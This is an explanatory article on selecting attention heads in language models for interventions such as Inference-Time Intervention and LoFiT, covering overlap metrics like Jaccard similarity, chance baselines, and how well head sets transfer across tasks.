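# Overlap and transfer of selected attention heads across tasks and models

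## What does it mean to select attention heads and intervene on them?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all such models are transformers, which gather information from earlier in the text through many small parallel units called attention heads. Researchers can alter the output of only a few dozen heads to change how a model behaves, for example to make its answers more truthful. They pick those heads by a score, usually computed on one task in one model. Researchers studying overlap and transfer test whether the same heads are selected for a different task, and whether heads chosen in one model are still the right ones to alter in another, especially one produced by training the first model further.

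Much of the founding work was done in 2023 and 2024 on open models of the time, such as Meta's Llama 2. The basic procedure has changed little since.

### What an attention head does

A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from them and adds it back, so a token's vector is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because layers affect one another only by reading from it and adding to it, and it does no processing itself.

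A layer has two parts. One, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each token separately. The other is attention, where information moves between tokens. At the current token, head number i in layer l compares that token's vector with the vectors of the tokens up to that point, using learned weight matrices, and converts the comparisons into attention weights a(j), positive numbers that sum to one. It then multiplies each token's vector x(j) by a further learned matrix, W_V, and takes the weighted average:

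z(l,i) = Σ_j a(j) · W_V x(j)

This average is the head's output. The notation z(l,i) comes from Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, a method that returns several times below. The output is short, 128 numbers in Llama 2-7B against 4,096 in the residual stream, so one more matrix, W_O, converts it to the stream's width before the layer adds it in. Leaving out a normalisation step, the attention part of a layer therefore does this to the stream:

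x ← x + Σ_i W_O(i) · z(l,i)

The outputs of a layer's heads are added together in the residual stream. Changing one head's output changes one term of that sum and leaves the other heads in the layer unchanged, although the change will affect later layers. Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head attends is separable from what it moves. The attention weights determine where it attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it moves, so an intervention can act on either.

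Llama 2-7B, which has seven billion parameters, has 1,024 attention heads (32 layers of 32). *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists 1,600 heads for the 13-billion-parameter version (40 layers of 40) and 5,120 for the 70-billion-parameter version (80 layers of 64). More recent models close in size to the 7B version have similar numbers of heads. *RealControlBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of controlling models, lists 1,152 for Qwen3-8B.

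Singling out a few dozen heads makes sense only if some heads matter more than others, and there was early evidence that they do. In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed heads one at a time from a translation model. In one of the model's attention components, removing a head changed the translation score by a statistically significant amount for only 8 of the 96 heads, and in half of those cases the score went up.

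### Score, select, intervene

Yin and colleagues give a definition that covers most of the methods. A localized intervention consists of a set T of K heads and a set V of vectors, one for each head in T. To find T, a scoring function assigns every head (l,i) in the network a number, and the K highest-scoring heads go in. Then, while the model runs, the method replaces the output of each selected head:

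z(l,i) ← z(l,i) + α · v(l,i)

Here v(l,i) is the offset vector for that head and α is a constant that sets its strength. The other heads keep their own output, and the model's pretrained weights do not change. K is small; Yin and colleagues used 32 of Llama 2-7B's heads, about 3%, in their main experiments.

The offset vector can be computed from the head's outputs or trained. One option in *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) is to run the model on true and false answers to the same questions, average a head's output over each group, and take the vector from the false average to the true one. The paper scales this vector by the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, so α gives the size of the shift in standard deviations. LoFiT instead trains the vectors on a few hundred labelled examples.

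Adding a fixed vector can have a sensible effect because every component of the model also adds to the residual stream. Replacing z with z + αv before the matrix W_O adds α · W_O v to the stream. *LocUS* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes an injected vector as having the same structural role as the output of one more module in that layer.

A method can also rescale a selected head's output by multiplying each entry by some factor. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (Lai, Fraser and Titov, 2025) combines scaling and shifting in the formula m ⊙ z + a, where z is the head's output, m holds the scaling factors, a is the vector added to shift the output, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Training determines whether each head is scaled, shifted, both or left alone.

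A method can also redirect the attention of the selected heads. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced PASTA, in which the user marks a passage of the prompt. In the selected heads, PASTA multiplies the attention weights on all other tokens by a small constant, 0.01 in the experiments, and rescales the weights to sum to one again. A head that had put 20% of its attention on the marked passage would now put about 96% there.

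Finally, ablation sets a head's output to zero or to its average over many inputs. It can suppress an unwanted behaviour, but researchers also use it to see what stops working.

Not everyone keeps a fixed number of heads. Tallini and colleagues keep each head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean, which on Mistral-7B left 41 or 42 of 1,024 heads, depending on the task. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) multiply every head's output by a factor that grows with its score, instead of selecting a subset.

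### Four families of selection score

**Probe accuracy.** A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues trained one linear probe per head to tell true answers from false ones, using the head's output at the last token of each question-answer pair. They scored each head by its probe's accuracy on pairs held back from training. The best head in LLaMA-7B, an earlier Meta model, reached 83.3%, compared with 50% for guessing.

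**Size of a learned scaling vector.** LoFiT gives every head its own vector A, replaces the head's output z with (1 + A) ⊙ z, and trains all these vectors together on the task while the model's own weights stay frozen. A penalty pushes the entries of A towards zero, so A is large only for heads where rescaling helps. Each head's score is the length of its A. After selecting heads by this score, LoFiT discards the scaling vectors and trains offset vectors for the selected heads instead.

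PASTA measures the effect of steering each attention head individually. It redirects one head's attention, runs the model on a sample of about 1,000 examples from a task, and records the performance before moving on to the next head. The ranking of heads by this performance is the task's profile.

**Causal or gradient-based importance.** Todd and colleagues gave a model prompts in which the worked examples had shuffled answers, so that it could not infer the task. They then replaced one head's output with that head's average output on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. Ablation scores instead measure how much worse the model does without the head. Both tests need a separate run for every head, so Michel and colleagues used a gradient to estimate how sensitive the model's error is to switching each head off, which covers all heads in the same forward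 and backward pass.

Recent methods still build on these ideas. *COMPASS* (2026), which steers models on reasoning problems, ranks heads by how much each one's contribution shifts the model's raw scores for the next token. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also uses each head's direct contribution to the predicted token's score, and tries a gradient-based measure as an alternative.

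The families measure different quantities. A probe shows that a simple classifier can read some information from a head's output, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, that the model may not use that information. An ablation shows that the model's output depends on the head, but not what the head carries. A learned scaling vector reflects the changes that were useful in training, and these may match neither what a probe measures nor what an ablation does. Two research groups could therefore study the same task in the same model and select different heads only because they scored them differently. Comparisons of head sets across tasks have to use the same scoring method, or the effect of the method can't be separated from the effect of the task.

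### Identity, ranking and vector

Suppose someone has found 32 heads for truthfulness in Llama 2-7B and wants to reuse the work elsewhere. What exactly would they be reusing?

Researchers might reuse only the list of 32 head addresses (l,i) and compute everything else afresh. LoFiT tests task-specificity this way, by training offset vectors for one task on the heads selected for another. Success would show that those heads are useful for both tasks, but not that both tasks need the same change there.

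They might instead use the full ranking of scores, as Choi and colleagues do. Two tasks could share their top 32 heads but rank the remaining 992 quite differently. Their scores could also agree closely over all 1,024 heads, yet small differences near the cut-off could lead them to select different heads.

In practice, neither the cut-off nor the exact order is very reliable. *HydraHead* (2026), which scores heads by removing them one at a time, finds individual ranks noisy even where the selected set as a whole is robust, because a backup head can compensate for the missing one and hide its importance. In *RealControlBench*, which used probes on Qwen3-8B, the instruction-following tasks were so easy to classify that the median head reached 100% accuracy on the 40 validation examples, and hundreds of heads tied for 48 places. The choice among tied heads is close to arbitrary, so a low overlap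 with another set would mean very little.

An offset vector may fail to transfer between tasks even when the selected head does, because the same head may serve both tasks but need its output shifted in a different direction for each. Reusing a vector is therefore a more demanding test than reusing only the head's location, since both the location and the direction must carry over.

Comparing heads between models adds a difficulty because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, together with all their weights, leaves the sum that reaches the residual stream unchanged. "Layer 14, head 18" therefore has no shared meaning in two models trained separately from random starting weights. Directions have the same problem. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the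 model's behavior. A vector copied out of one model is thus expressed in coordinates specific to that model. Head positions and vectors can have the same meaning in two models only if the models have a common origin.

### Base models, instruction tuning and model families

Developers first pretrain a network to predict the next token over a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues text but has not yet been trained to carry out requests. In instruction tuning, developers train the base model further on instructions paired with good responses. They commonly follow this with training on human preferences or on automatically checked answers.

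Few developers publish a model's intermediate training stages, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open set of models, releases those checkpoints and the data along with the final models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of what post-training changes inside models, uses these releases to follow three training paths from the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one that applies reinforcement learning (training by reward) without first training on instruction examples.

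Further training adjusts a model's existing weights and normally leaves the arrangement of layers and heads unchanged. Each head in the base model then has a counterpart with the same layer and head index in every model trained from it, so we can ask whether the counterpart still matters for the same things. Models further trained from the same pretrained weights form a model family.

A family can include models that accept images as well as text. In the one Choi and colleagues study, Llama 2-7B is the base of Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, and Vicuna-7B is the base of LLaVA-1.5 and LLaVA-NeXT, which both accept images. Mistral-7B is about the same size but was pretrained separately, so it is not part of the family. Models with the same brand name can also belong to different families. Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, for example, were pretrained separately and have different numbers of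 heads.

### What depends on the answer

If head sets are specific to the task and the model, a developer must repeat the selection for each behaviour and again at each release. Scoring heads requires task data and access to the model's internals, and a method that steers each head separately needs a thousand or more evaluations per task. Several methods are meant to avoid this repetition. The PASTA paper describes its profiling as "performed only once" for a given model. Choi and colleagues propose scoring the heads of a base model and applying the scores to its descendants without probing each one. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026), a comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, goes further and predicts that control tools calibrated on base models will work directly on their instruction-tuned counterparts.

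It also matters whether a set of selected heads explains how the model works. Selecting the same heads for truthfulness and a related behaviour does not establish that one circuit, a connected group of components that carries out a particular computation, produces both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, treats locating a behaviour as a useful starting point rather than a complete analysis, because a transformer can represent and process the same information in many components at once. A set of heads may be a good place to intervene on a computation that happens mostly in other components, and interventions on two sets with no heads in common may affect the same computation.

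## How is the overlap of two head sets measured, and how much would chance give?

Suppose a researcher selects 32 heads for truthfulness in Llama 2-7B and another 32 for multi-step reasoning, and ten heads are on both lists. Whether ten is a lot depends on how many heads two random lists would share, and on how many the truthfulness list would share with a second truthfulness list selected from fresh data. Papers also use different denominators, so the same overlap can be reported as 0.31 (10 of the 32 heads on each list) or 0.19 (10 of the 54 distinct heads across both lists).

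### Overlap fraction and Jaccard similarity

Take two sets A and B of K heads each. The overlap fraction is the number of shared heads divided by the size of one set:

o = |A ∩ B| / K

Jaccard similarity divides the same number by the count of distinct heads in both sets together:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

If the sets share oK heads, the two together contain 2K − oK distinct heads, because simply adding K and K counts the shared ones twice. So

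J = oK / (2K − oK) = o / (2 − o)

and, in the other direction, o = 2J / (1 + J). For the ten shared heads, o = 10/32 = 0.31 and J = 10/54 = 0.19. The two measures agree only at 0 and 1. An overlap fraction of one half is a Jaccard similarity of one third.

Papers do not always name these measures correctly. Yin and colleagues report a "Jaccard similarity" in LoFiT, but their formula divides by the size of one set, so the figures are overlap fractions. A value of one third in that paper corresponds to a true Jaccard of 0.2, so comparing LoFiT's figures directly with Jaccard values from other papers makes its head sets look more alike than they are. *AttentionSwitch* (2026), a defence against jailbreak prompts that learns which heads to rescale, reports both measures. Its training runs with different random seeds select sets with a mean Jaccard of 0.583, which corresponds to 73.6% of heads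 shared.

Methods that keep every head above some threshold produce sets of different sizes, and the Jaccard index J then cannot reach 1. If all 8 heads of a small set belong to a set of 32, J is 0.25. Dividing the number of shared heads by the size of the smaller set gives 1 instead. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) reports both measures for heads selected under two different scores. One pair of selections has an overlap of 56.4% by Jaccard and 78.7% by what the paper calls minimum-overlap coverage.

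### What two random sets share

In a model with N heads, each head in A has a K/N chance of also being in a randomly drawn B, so the expected number of shared heads is K²/N. With N = 1,024 and K = 32, the expected overlap is one head, or about 3% of the set.

The full distribution is the hypergeometric, the one for drawing without replacement. Write C(a,b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a. The probability of sharing exactly x heads is then

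P(x) = C(K, x) · C(N − K, K − x) / C(N, K)

For these numbers, two random sets share no head 36% of the time, one head 38% and two heads 19%. They share four or more about 1.5% of the time. The probability that they share ten or more is 8.0 × 10⁻⁹, roughly one in 125 million.

Ten shared heads are therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but 22 of the 32 heads still differ. The tiny probability is evidence that the two sets are related, which is a much weaker claim than that they are similar.

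Chance overlap grows with the share of the model that a method selects. *AttentionSwitch* gives a random reference of 20%, the overlap expected if each set contained a fifth of the heads, so its 73.6% is less far above chance than the same figure would be for a 32-head set. Chance overlap can be especially high when there are few components to choose from. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained small transformers to predict steps of formal proofs, extracted circuits from them, and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections. Two extractions from the same model had a Jaccard similarity of 0.78 to 0.80, only slightly above the random baseline of 0.75 to 0.77 for sets of that size.

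Some papers report overlap as a multiple of chance, which can mislead when models differ in size. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compares the heads selected for sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief) with those selected for judging statements true or false. Each set contains K heads, where K is the square root of the model's total number of heads, N, rounded up. About one shared head is therefore expected by chance in every model. In Gemma-2-2B the two sets share 13 of 15 heads, 12 times chance. In Llama-3.1-70B they share 57 of 72, which is 56 times chance even though the shared fraction is lower. Pandey notes this inflation and also reports the fraction.

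### Allowing for layers

The calculation above treats every head in the model as equally likely to be picked, but Yin and colleagues found that the heads for a given task cluster in neighbouring layers. Two tasks that both draw on the middle layers might therefore share several heads by chance, even if they otherwise use different ones.

A stricter null fixes the number of heads each set has in each layer and randomises only which heads are chosen within the layer. Suppose both 32-head sets have four heads in each of the same eight layers, with 32 heads to a layer. The expected overlap by chance is then four heads instead of one, and the probability of sharing ten or more rises to about 0.0025. If both sets instead have eight heads in each of the same four layers, the expected overlap is eight, and chance gives ten or more about a quarter of the time, so ten shared heads would be little evidence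 that the sets overlap more than chance predicts.

Pandey tested the overlap in eight models by shuffling the head labels within each layer 10,000 times. The overlap was significant in all eight at p < 10⁻⁴, the lowest bound that 10,000 shuffles can give. The test did not include Phi-4, the model with the smallest shared fraction.

The simpler null is still useful because a layer-matched null can remove real similarity between tasks. If two tasks use the same layers because they need similar processing, the layer-matched null subtracts that similarity. A paper can report comparisons with both nulls.

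Interventions also need a comparison with random heads from the same layers. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected heads in Pythia-410M, a small open model with 384 heads, using artificial prompts made of repeated symbols. They varied how often two symbols occurred and looked for the heads that carried the effect of this count to the model's choice between two answer words. Then they ablated eight of these heads while the model judged which of two states had more written reports supporting it. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer and 15.2 points for heads selected on the written reports themselves. The effect of the transferred heads therefore isn't explained just by which layers they are in.

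### Measures that use the whole ranking

Correlations use all the scores, most of which are discarded when a head set is selected. Pearson's correlation compares the scores directly, so a few heads with very large scores can largely determine the result. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank, which gives the 1,000th head as much weight as the first.

A rank correlation over all heads has a drawback when only the top few dozen matter. In Phi-4, Pandey's rankings for sycophancy and for lying on instruction have a Spearman correlation of 0.89 over all 1,600 heads, but only ten heads are in the top 40 of both. In Qwen3-8B, the correlation is almost the same, at 0.91, but 25 of the top 34 heads are shared. The top 40 are only 2.5% of Phi-4's heads, so broad agreement about the other 97.5% is enough for a high coefficient.

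The measured agreement between two sets of head scores also depends on whether the sign of each score is kept. *Rewired or Gated?* scores heads by whether they push a model towards an answer in the prompt or towards one it has memorised. The Spearman correlations between the scores in base and instruction-tuned models are 0.82 to 0.91 when the sign is ignored and 0.65 to 0.84 when it is kept.

Rank-biased overlap is a compromise. It computes the overlap fraction A(d) of the top d heads at every depth d and averages these fractions with weights that shrink down the list:

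RBO = (1 − p) · Σ_d p^(d−1) · A(d)

The constant p, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the weights shrink. At p = 0.9, the value used in *Rewired or Gated?*, the first ten ranks carry about 86% of the weight. Rank-biased overlap can distinguish cases that have the same Jaccard score. In that study, all three model pairs share eight of their top ten connections between components, but rank-biased overlap is 0.83 for Llama and Gemma and 0.53 for Qwen, where the order near the top has changed more. However, heads ranked 20th to 32nd barely count, even though an intervention on 32 heads would use them all.

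Yin and colleagues also compare the depths of the heads in each set. They turn each set into a distribution over layers and compute the earth mover's distance, the least total movement, in layers, that would turn one distribution into the other. They use this measure because nearby heads may have similar functions, which Jaccard does not capture. But the distance is zero whenever the two sets have matching head counts in each layer, even if they share no heads.

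### Where the cut-off falls

The number of items kept can decide the verdict. *Rewired or Gated?* ranks the connections, or edges, between components in three base models and their instruction-tuned versions. These are the Jaccard similarities at different cut-offs:

| Model pair | Top 10 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
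| Qwen-2.5-3B | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

The study set its thresholds in advance, counting overlap above 0.6 as high and below 0.3 as low. For the top 10 heads, all three pairs have high overlap. For the top 1,000, all three fall between the thresholds. For the top 50, which the study uses for its conclusions, only Llama's overlap is high, at just above 0.6.

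Even after the decline, the overlap is well above chance. The smallest of these networks has about 87,000 edges, and two random sets of 1,000 would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.006. The top-10 figures are also very coarse. A single edge can change a result from "high" to "not high", since eight shared edges give 0.67 and seven give 0.54.

Overlap can fall or rise as the sets grow. For heads, the same study finds that Qwen's similarity on one kind of prompt drops from 0.82 at the top 10 to 0.54 at the top 20, while Gemma's on another kind rises from 0.67 to 0.90. Once the heads have been scored, comparing several cut-offs takes little compute. Pandey tried six values of K from 5 to 50 on ten models and found overlap well above chance at every one.

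Ties at the cut-off can distort the measured overlap even more. Sheng and Fu compared the top ten heads of a standard model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.666. But many heads had equal scores, and the program broke ties by taking heads in numerical order, which favours the same low-numbered heads in both models. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, using the same models and scores, the similarity fell to 0.028.

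### How well does a selection agree with itself?

Repeating a head selection for the same task rarely gives exactly the same set. The agreement between repeats sets a noise ceiling on the agreement one can expect between tasks. If two selections for truthfulness share 24 of 32 heads, then an overlap of ten heads with a reasoning task should be compared with 24 rather than 32.

In a small example from Li, Khargonekar and Shen, their method selected about seven heads per run when the symbols were in random order. Among three runs with different seeds, the lowest Jaccard similarity between two sets was 5/9, or 0.56. Chance would give well under one shared head, so the selection is clearly repeatable to some extent, but rerunning with a different seed can lower the similarity this far.

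They also changed the pair of answer words and selected heads again. The new sets had a mean similarity to the original of 0.61 for "yes" and "no", 0.39 for "A" and "B", and 0.24 for "cat" and "dog". Changing the seed alone can give a similarity of 0.56, so 0.61 is weak evidence that the new answer words need different heads. The other two figures are well below 0.56. The comparison is rough, because these averages cover four ways of ordering the symbols and the seed figure covers only one.

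The fair ceiling for overlap between two tasks comes from repeats on separate samples of one task, because two tasks always differ in their data. Rerunning with a new seed on the same data tends to set that ceiling too high. For the three fixed orderings, all five runs selected identical sets, but they had also seen identical prompts. Li, Khargonekar and Shen note that this does not test stability on new prompts.

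The most systematic study of this noise concerns edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeatedly extracted circuits for three simple language tasks from GPT-2 small and from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test they drew 100 bootstrap datasets by sampling the original with replacement, so each repeated some examples and omitted about a third. The resulting circuits had a mean Jaccard similarity of 0.561. The mean was 0.790 with newly generated data and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

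The instability begins with the scores. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured each edge's effect exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was often close to half its mean. With the usual fast gradient-based approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Applying a cut-off to these noisy averages then turns small differences in them into different lists of edges.

Analysis settings added more variation. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, some combinations of settings produced circuits whose similarity to the median circuit was below 0.1. Some of these circuits had fewer than ten edges, so changing one or two edges changes the similarity a lot. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds similarities of only 0.25 to 0.60 between the edges that different discovery methods select for the same task.

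Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest a mean Jaccard above 0.8, over at least 100 bootstrap samples, as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. This threshold needs to be reported with the overlap expected by chance, since Sheng and Fu's repeated extractions come close to 0.8 when random sets already reach 0.75. Overlap is also a stricter test for edges than for heads, because a head can stay important while its connections change, so these numbers should not be used as the upper limit for a study of head sets. *AttentionSwitch*, which compares heads, finds that 71% to 79% of them are shared between seeds, depending on the model.

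Selecting heads from more data can raise the ceiling on overlap. *Intrinsic Attention as Navigator* (2026), which uses attention heads to retrieve documents, selects eight heads from a single layer. Selections from part of the data matched the final set completely after 100 examples on one dataset and 250 on another. A better scoring method can also raise the ceiling. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) replaced the standard gradient-based score with one that follows each component's activation more closely as the input changes. Circuits from different samples then agreed at least as well as they had with the standard score, and often better.

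Low overlap between repeat runs can itself be a finding. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) searches image encoders for heads that respond to written words. Repeat runs selected nearly the same heads in two encoders. In a third, InternVL's, the similarity between runs fell from 1.0 in the shallowest selected layer to 0.25 in the deepest, and intervening on the selected heads had no effect. The paper interprets this to mean that InternVL's encoder has no localised circuit to find.

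Differences in prompt wording are harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit from GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement prompts. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Méloux and colleagues' much higher figure for paraphrases doesn't contradict this, because they averaged scores over whole datasets and did not paraphrase the agreement task. But the noise ceiling still depends on how broadly a researcher defines the task. If all the truthfulness prompts use one template and all the reasoning prompts use another, a difference between templates can be mistaken for a difference between tasks.

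## Do heads selected for one task work when another task is trained on them?

Training a second task on heads selected for the first usually improves the model a great deal. Whether these heads work as well as the second task's own depends on the task and on how much freedom the training has to adapt. The main evidence is a head-swap test that Yin and colleagues ran in 2024 with LoFiT, on models that are now two to three years old. They selected heads for one task, trained an intervention for a different task on them, and compared the results with those from the second task's own heads and from random heads.

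### LoFiT's two steps

LoFiT uses the same labelled examples twice, first to choose heads and then to train the vectors it adds to them. The first step trains the scaling vectors A(l,i), which multiply each head's output by 1 + A(l,i), entry by entry. Their entries start close to zero, so the model is almost unchanged at first, and training adjusts them to minimise

L(A) + λ · Σ |A|

L is the model's error on the examples. The sum of the absolute values of all the entries is an L1 penalty, and λ sets how strongly it pulls the entries towards zero. T is the set of the K heads with the largest norm ‖A(l,i)‖.

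The second step trains an offset vector v(l,i) for each head in T, and the model adds that head's same vector at every token. When T contains 32 heads of Llama 2-7B, this step trains 32 × 128 = 4,096 numbers, compared with the model's seven billion parameters.

Yin and colleagues select heads by scaling, although their final intervention is an offset. They also tried training offsets on every head and keeping the heads with the largest ones. Over three models and three tasks, average accuracy was 73.4% with selection by scaling, 69.9% with selection by offset size, and 69.4% with random heads. They suggest that scaling overfits less because it can only amplify or suppress what a head already computes.

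### The head-swap test

The test used three tasks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and the score is how often the model gives the highest probability to the one correct answer among four or five. In the version of MQuAKE used here, the model is told to imagine that some fact is different and must answer a question that depends on the change. In CLUTRR, the model reads a short story about a family and must work out how two of its members are related. The training sets were small, with 326, 134 and 300 examples respectively.

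Yin and colleagues selected 16 heads in Gemma-7B, 32 in Llama 2-7B and 48 in Llama 2-13B, about 3% of the heads in each model. They trained each task's offset vectors on the heads selected for each of the other tasks. They checked the differences with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the test questions and compares both versions of the model on each sample.

On TruthfulQA and MQuAKE, training the task's own heads worked better than training another task's heads in all three models. Using another task's heads lowered TruthfulQA scores by as much as 10 percentage points, and on Llama 2-13B it could be worse than using random heads. The models did well on CLUTRR whichever task the heads came from. Yin and colleagues suggest that CLUTRR is easy enough for a model to learn without task-specific heads.

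The bootstrap covers uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but not from repeating the selection or training with another seed. Training for TruthfulQA also used direct preference optimization on pairs of truthful and untruthful answers, while training for the other tasks used only correct answers. This difference could partly explain why TruthfulQA depends more on its own heads.

The selection settings also differed on Llama 2-7B, where CLUTRR had a λ ten times larger and a learning rate ten times smaller than TruthfulQA. These differences alone could lead to different heads. But on Llama 2-13B, all three tasks had the same λ and learning rate in the selection step, and TruthfulQA and MQuAKE still did best with the heads selected for them.

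### How much the selected sets overlap

In every model, the sets for any two tasks share less than a third of their heads: at most 5 of 16 in Gemma-7B, 10 of 32 in Llama 2-7B and 15 of 48 in Llama 2-13B. Two random sets would share about one head in each model, so the selected sets are related but mostly different. Repeating the selection for the same task with a new seed gave roughly the same set, so seed noise alone doesn't explain the low overlap between tasks. New examples might have changed the sets more than a new seed did.

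A task's heads cluster in neighbouring layers, and in both Llama 2 models the clusters for different tasks peak at clearly different layers. Gemma's pattern differs from Llama's. The heads for some pairs of tasks are further apart, by earth mover's distance, than a task's heads are from a random set. This can happen because a random set is spread over all the layers, so it always has some heads near any peak.

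The overlap between two tasks' selected heads did not predict how much performance a task lost when it was trained on the other's heads. CLUTRR's heads overlap with the other tasks' heads as little as those tasks' heads overlap with each other, yet CLUTRR lost little or no performance when trained on heads selected for another task. Low overlap therefore shows that the selection depends on the task, but not that the task needs those particular heads.

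### How much is the choice of heads worth?

The random-head results put the effect in proportion. These are the accuracies in percent before any training, after training offset vectors on random heads, and after training them on the task's own heads:

| Model | Task | Before training | Random heads | Own heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | TruthfulQA | 31.5 | 55.2 | 60.5 |
| Gemma-7B | MQuAKE | 23.3 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
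| Gemma-7B | CLUTRR | 60.2 | 86.0 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2-7B | TruthfulQA | 28.4 | 46.6 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-7B | MQuAKE | 18.9 | 71.9 | 73.4 |
| Llama 2-7B | CLUTRR | 64.7 | 88.0 | 89.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | TruthfulQA | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| Llama 2-13B | MQuAKE | 25.4 | 67.1 | 76.2 |
| Llama 2-13B | CLUTRR | 64.7 | 90.7 | 89.7 |

On Llama 2-7B, random heads average 68.8% and selected heads average 73.7%. Most of that gap comes from TruthfulQA, where selected heads score 11.5 points higher; the gain is less than two points on each of the other tasks. On Llama 2-13B, the largest gain is on MQuAKE, and random heads beat selected ones on CLUTRR by one point, or four or five of the 450 test questions.

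Averaged over the three tasks, training random heads produces 87% to 90% of the total improvement in each model. Selecting the right heads adds the remaining 10% to 13%. That can still matter in practice, but most of the improvement does not require selecting the task's own heads.

On Llama 2-7B, using random heads lowered the TruthfulQA score by 11.5 points. If using another task's heads never lowered scores by more than 10 points in any model, then those heads were probably slightly better than random ones on Llama 2-7B.

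Some choices are much worse than random, though. On Llama 2-13B, choosing heads by the size of their trained offsets gave 40.1% on TruthfulQA, 14 points below random heads. Choosing whole layers with a probe gave 31.5%, barely above the untrained model. Concentrating the heads in one place may be part of the problem, but it can't be all of it, because Yin and colleagues found that drawing the same number of random heads from each layer also worked worse than drawing freely from the whole model. Drawing more random heads from the important layers was worse than drawing freely too.

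The number of heads probably matters as well. On MQuAKE and CLUTRR, accuracy rises with K until the set contains 10% to 20% of the heads, then levels off. Yin and colleagues attribute this to smaller sets having few trained parameters. They ran the swap at 3%, where the result depends more on each head. Borrowed heads might hurt performance less at 10%, but they did not test this.

### Why training can make up for a poor choice

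Inference-Time Intervention computes its offset vectors from the attention heads' outputs instead of training them. With heads selected by probe accuracy in Llama 2-7B, its computed vectors scored 33.4% on TruthfulQA, 34.5% on MQuAKE and 68.2% on CLUTRR. When Yin and colleagues trained vectors on probe-selected heads instead, the scores rose to 57.1%, 73.8% and 86.7%. Trained vectors beat the computed ones on all three tasks even when the heads were chosen at random, so training the vectors mattered more than choosing the heads.

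This may be because an offset adds the same term, W_O v, to the residual stream regardless of what the head attends to or computes, so the head serves only as a place to add a vector. Other heads in the same layer add to the stream at the same point, so a vector trained on one of them can often have a similar effect.

The heads are still not fully interchangeable. An offset in Llama 2-7B has 128 entries and the residual stream has 4,096, so each head can push the stream in only a limited range of directions. A head's depth also matters, because the change can affect only later components. A poor set of heads restricts which changes training can make, but with 32 heads, many combinations may work.

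A poor set may also just learn more slowly. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a related case in which training changes the weights inside a subset S of the heads. If training follows the gradient in very small steps, the error L falls at the rate

−dL/dt = ‖∇_S L‖²

where ∇_S L is the gradient with respect to the trainable numbers in S. The same derivation applies to offset vectors. Heads with large gradients improve the model fastest at first, and others may catch up if training lasts long enough and a good solution is within their reach. LoFiT trained for only five passes over a few hundred examples, so some of the loss on borrowed heads could be unfinished learning.

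### What the trained vectors contain

Even if many heads can work for a task, the offset, which is the vector added at those heads, may be specific to that task. Yin and colleagues examined the offsets with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the matrix the model uses to score possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of which words the vector promotes.

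In Llama 2-7B, several vectors trained on CLUTRR promote family words. The top tokens for head 7 in layer 19 include "cousin", "father", "uncle" and "sister", and those for head 26 in layer 22 include "parent" and "ancest", the beginning of "ancestor". Some of these family terms do not appear in the training data, which suggests that the vectors represent a more general concept than the list of correct answers. Vectors trained on TruthfulQA promote words that qualify a statement, such as "actual", "except" and "rarely".

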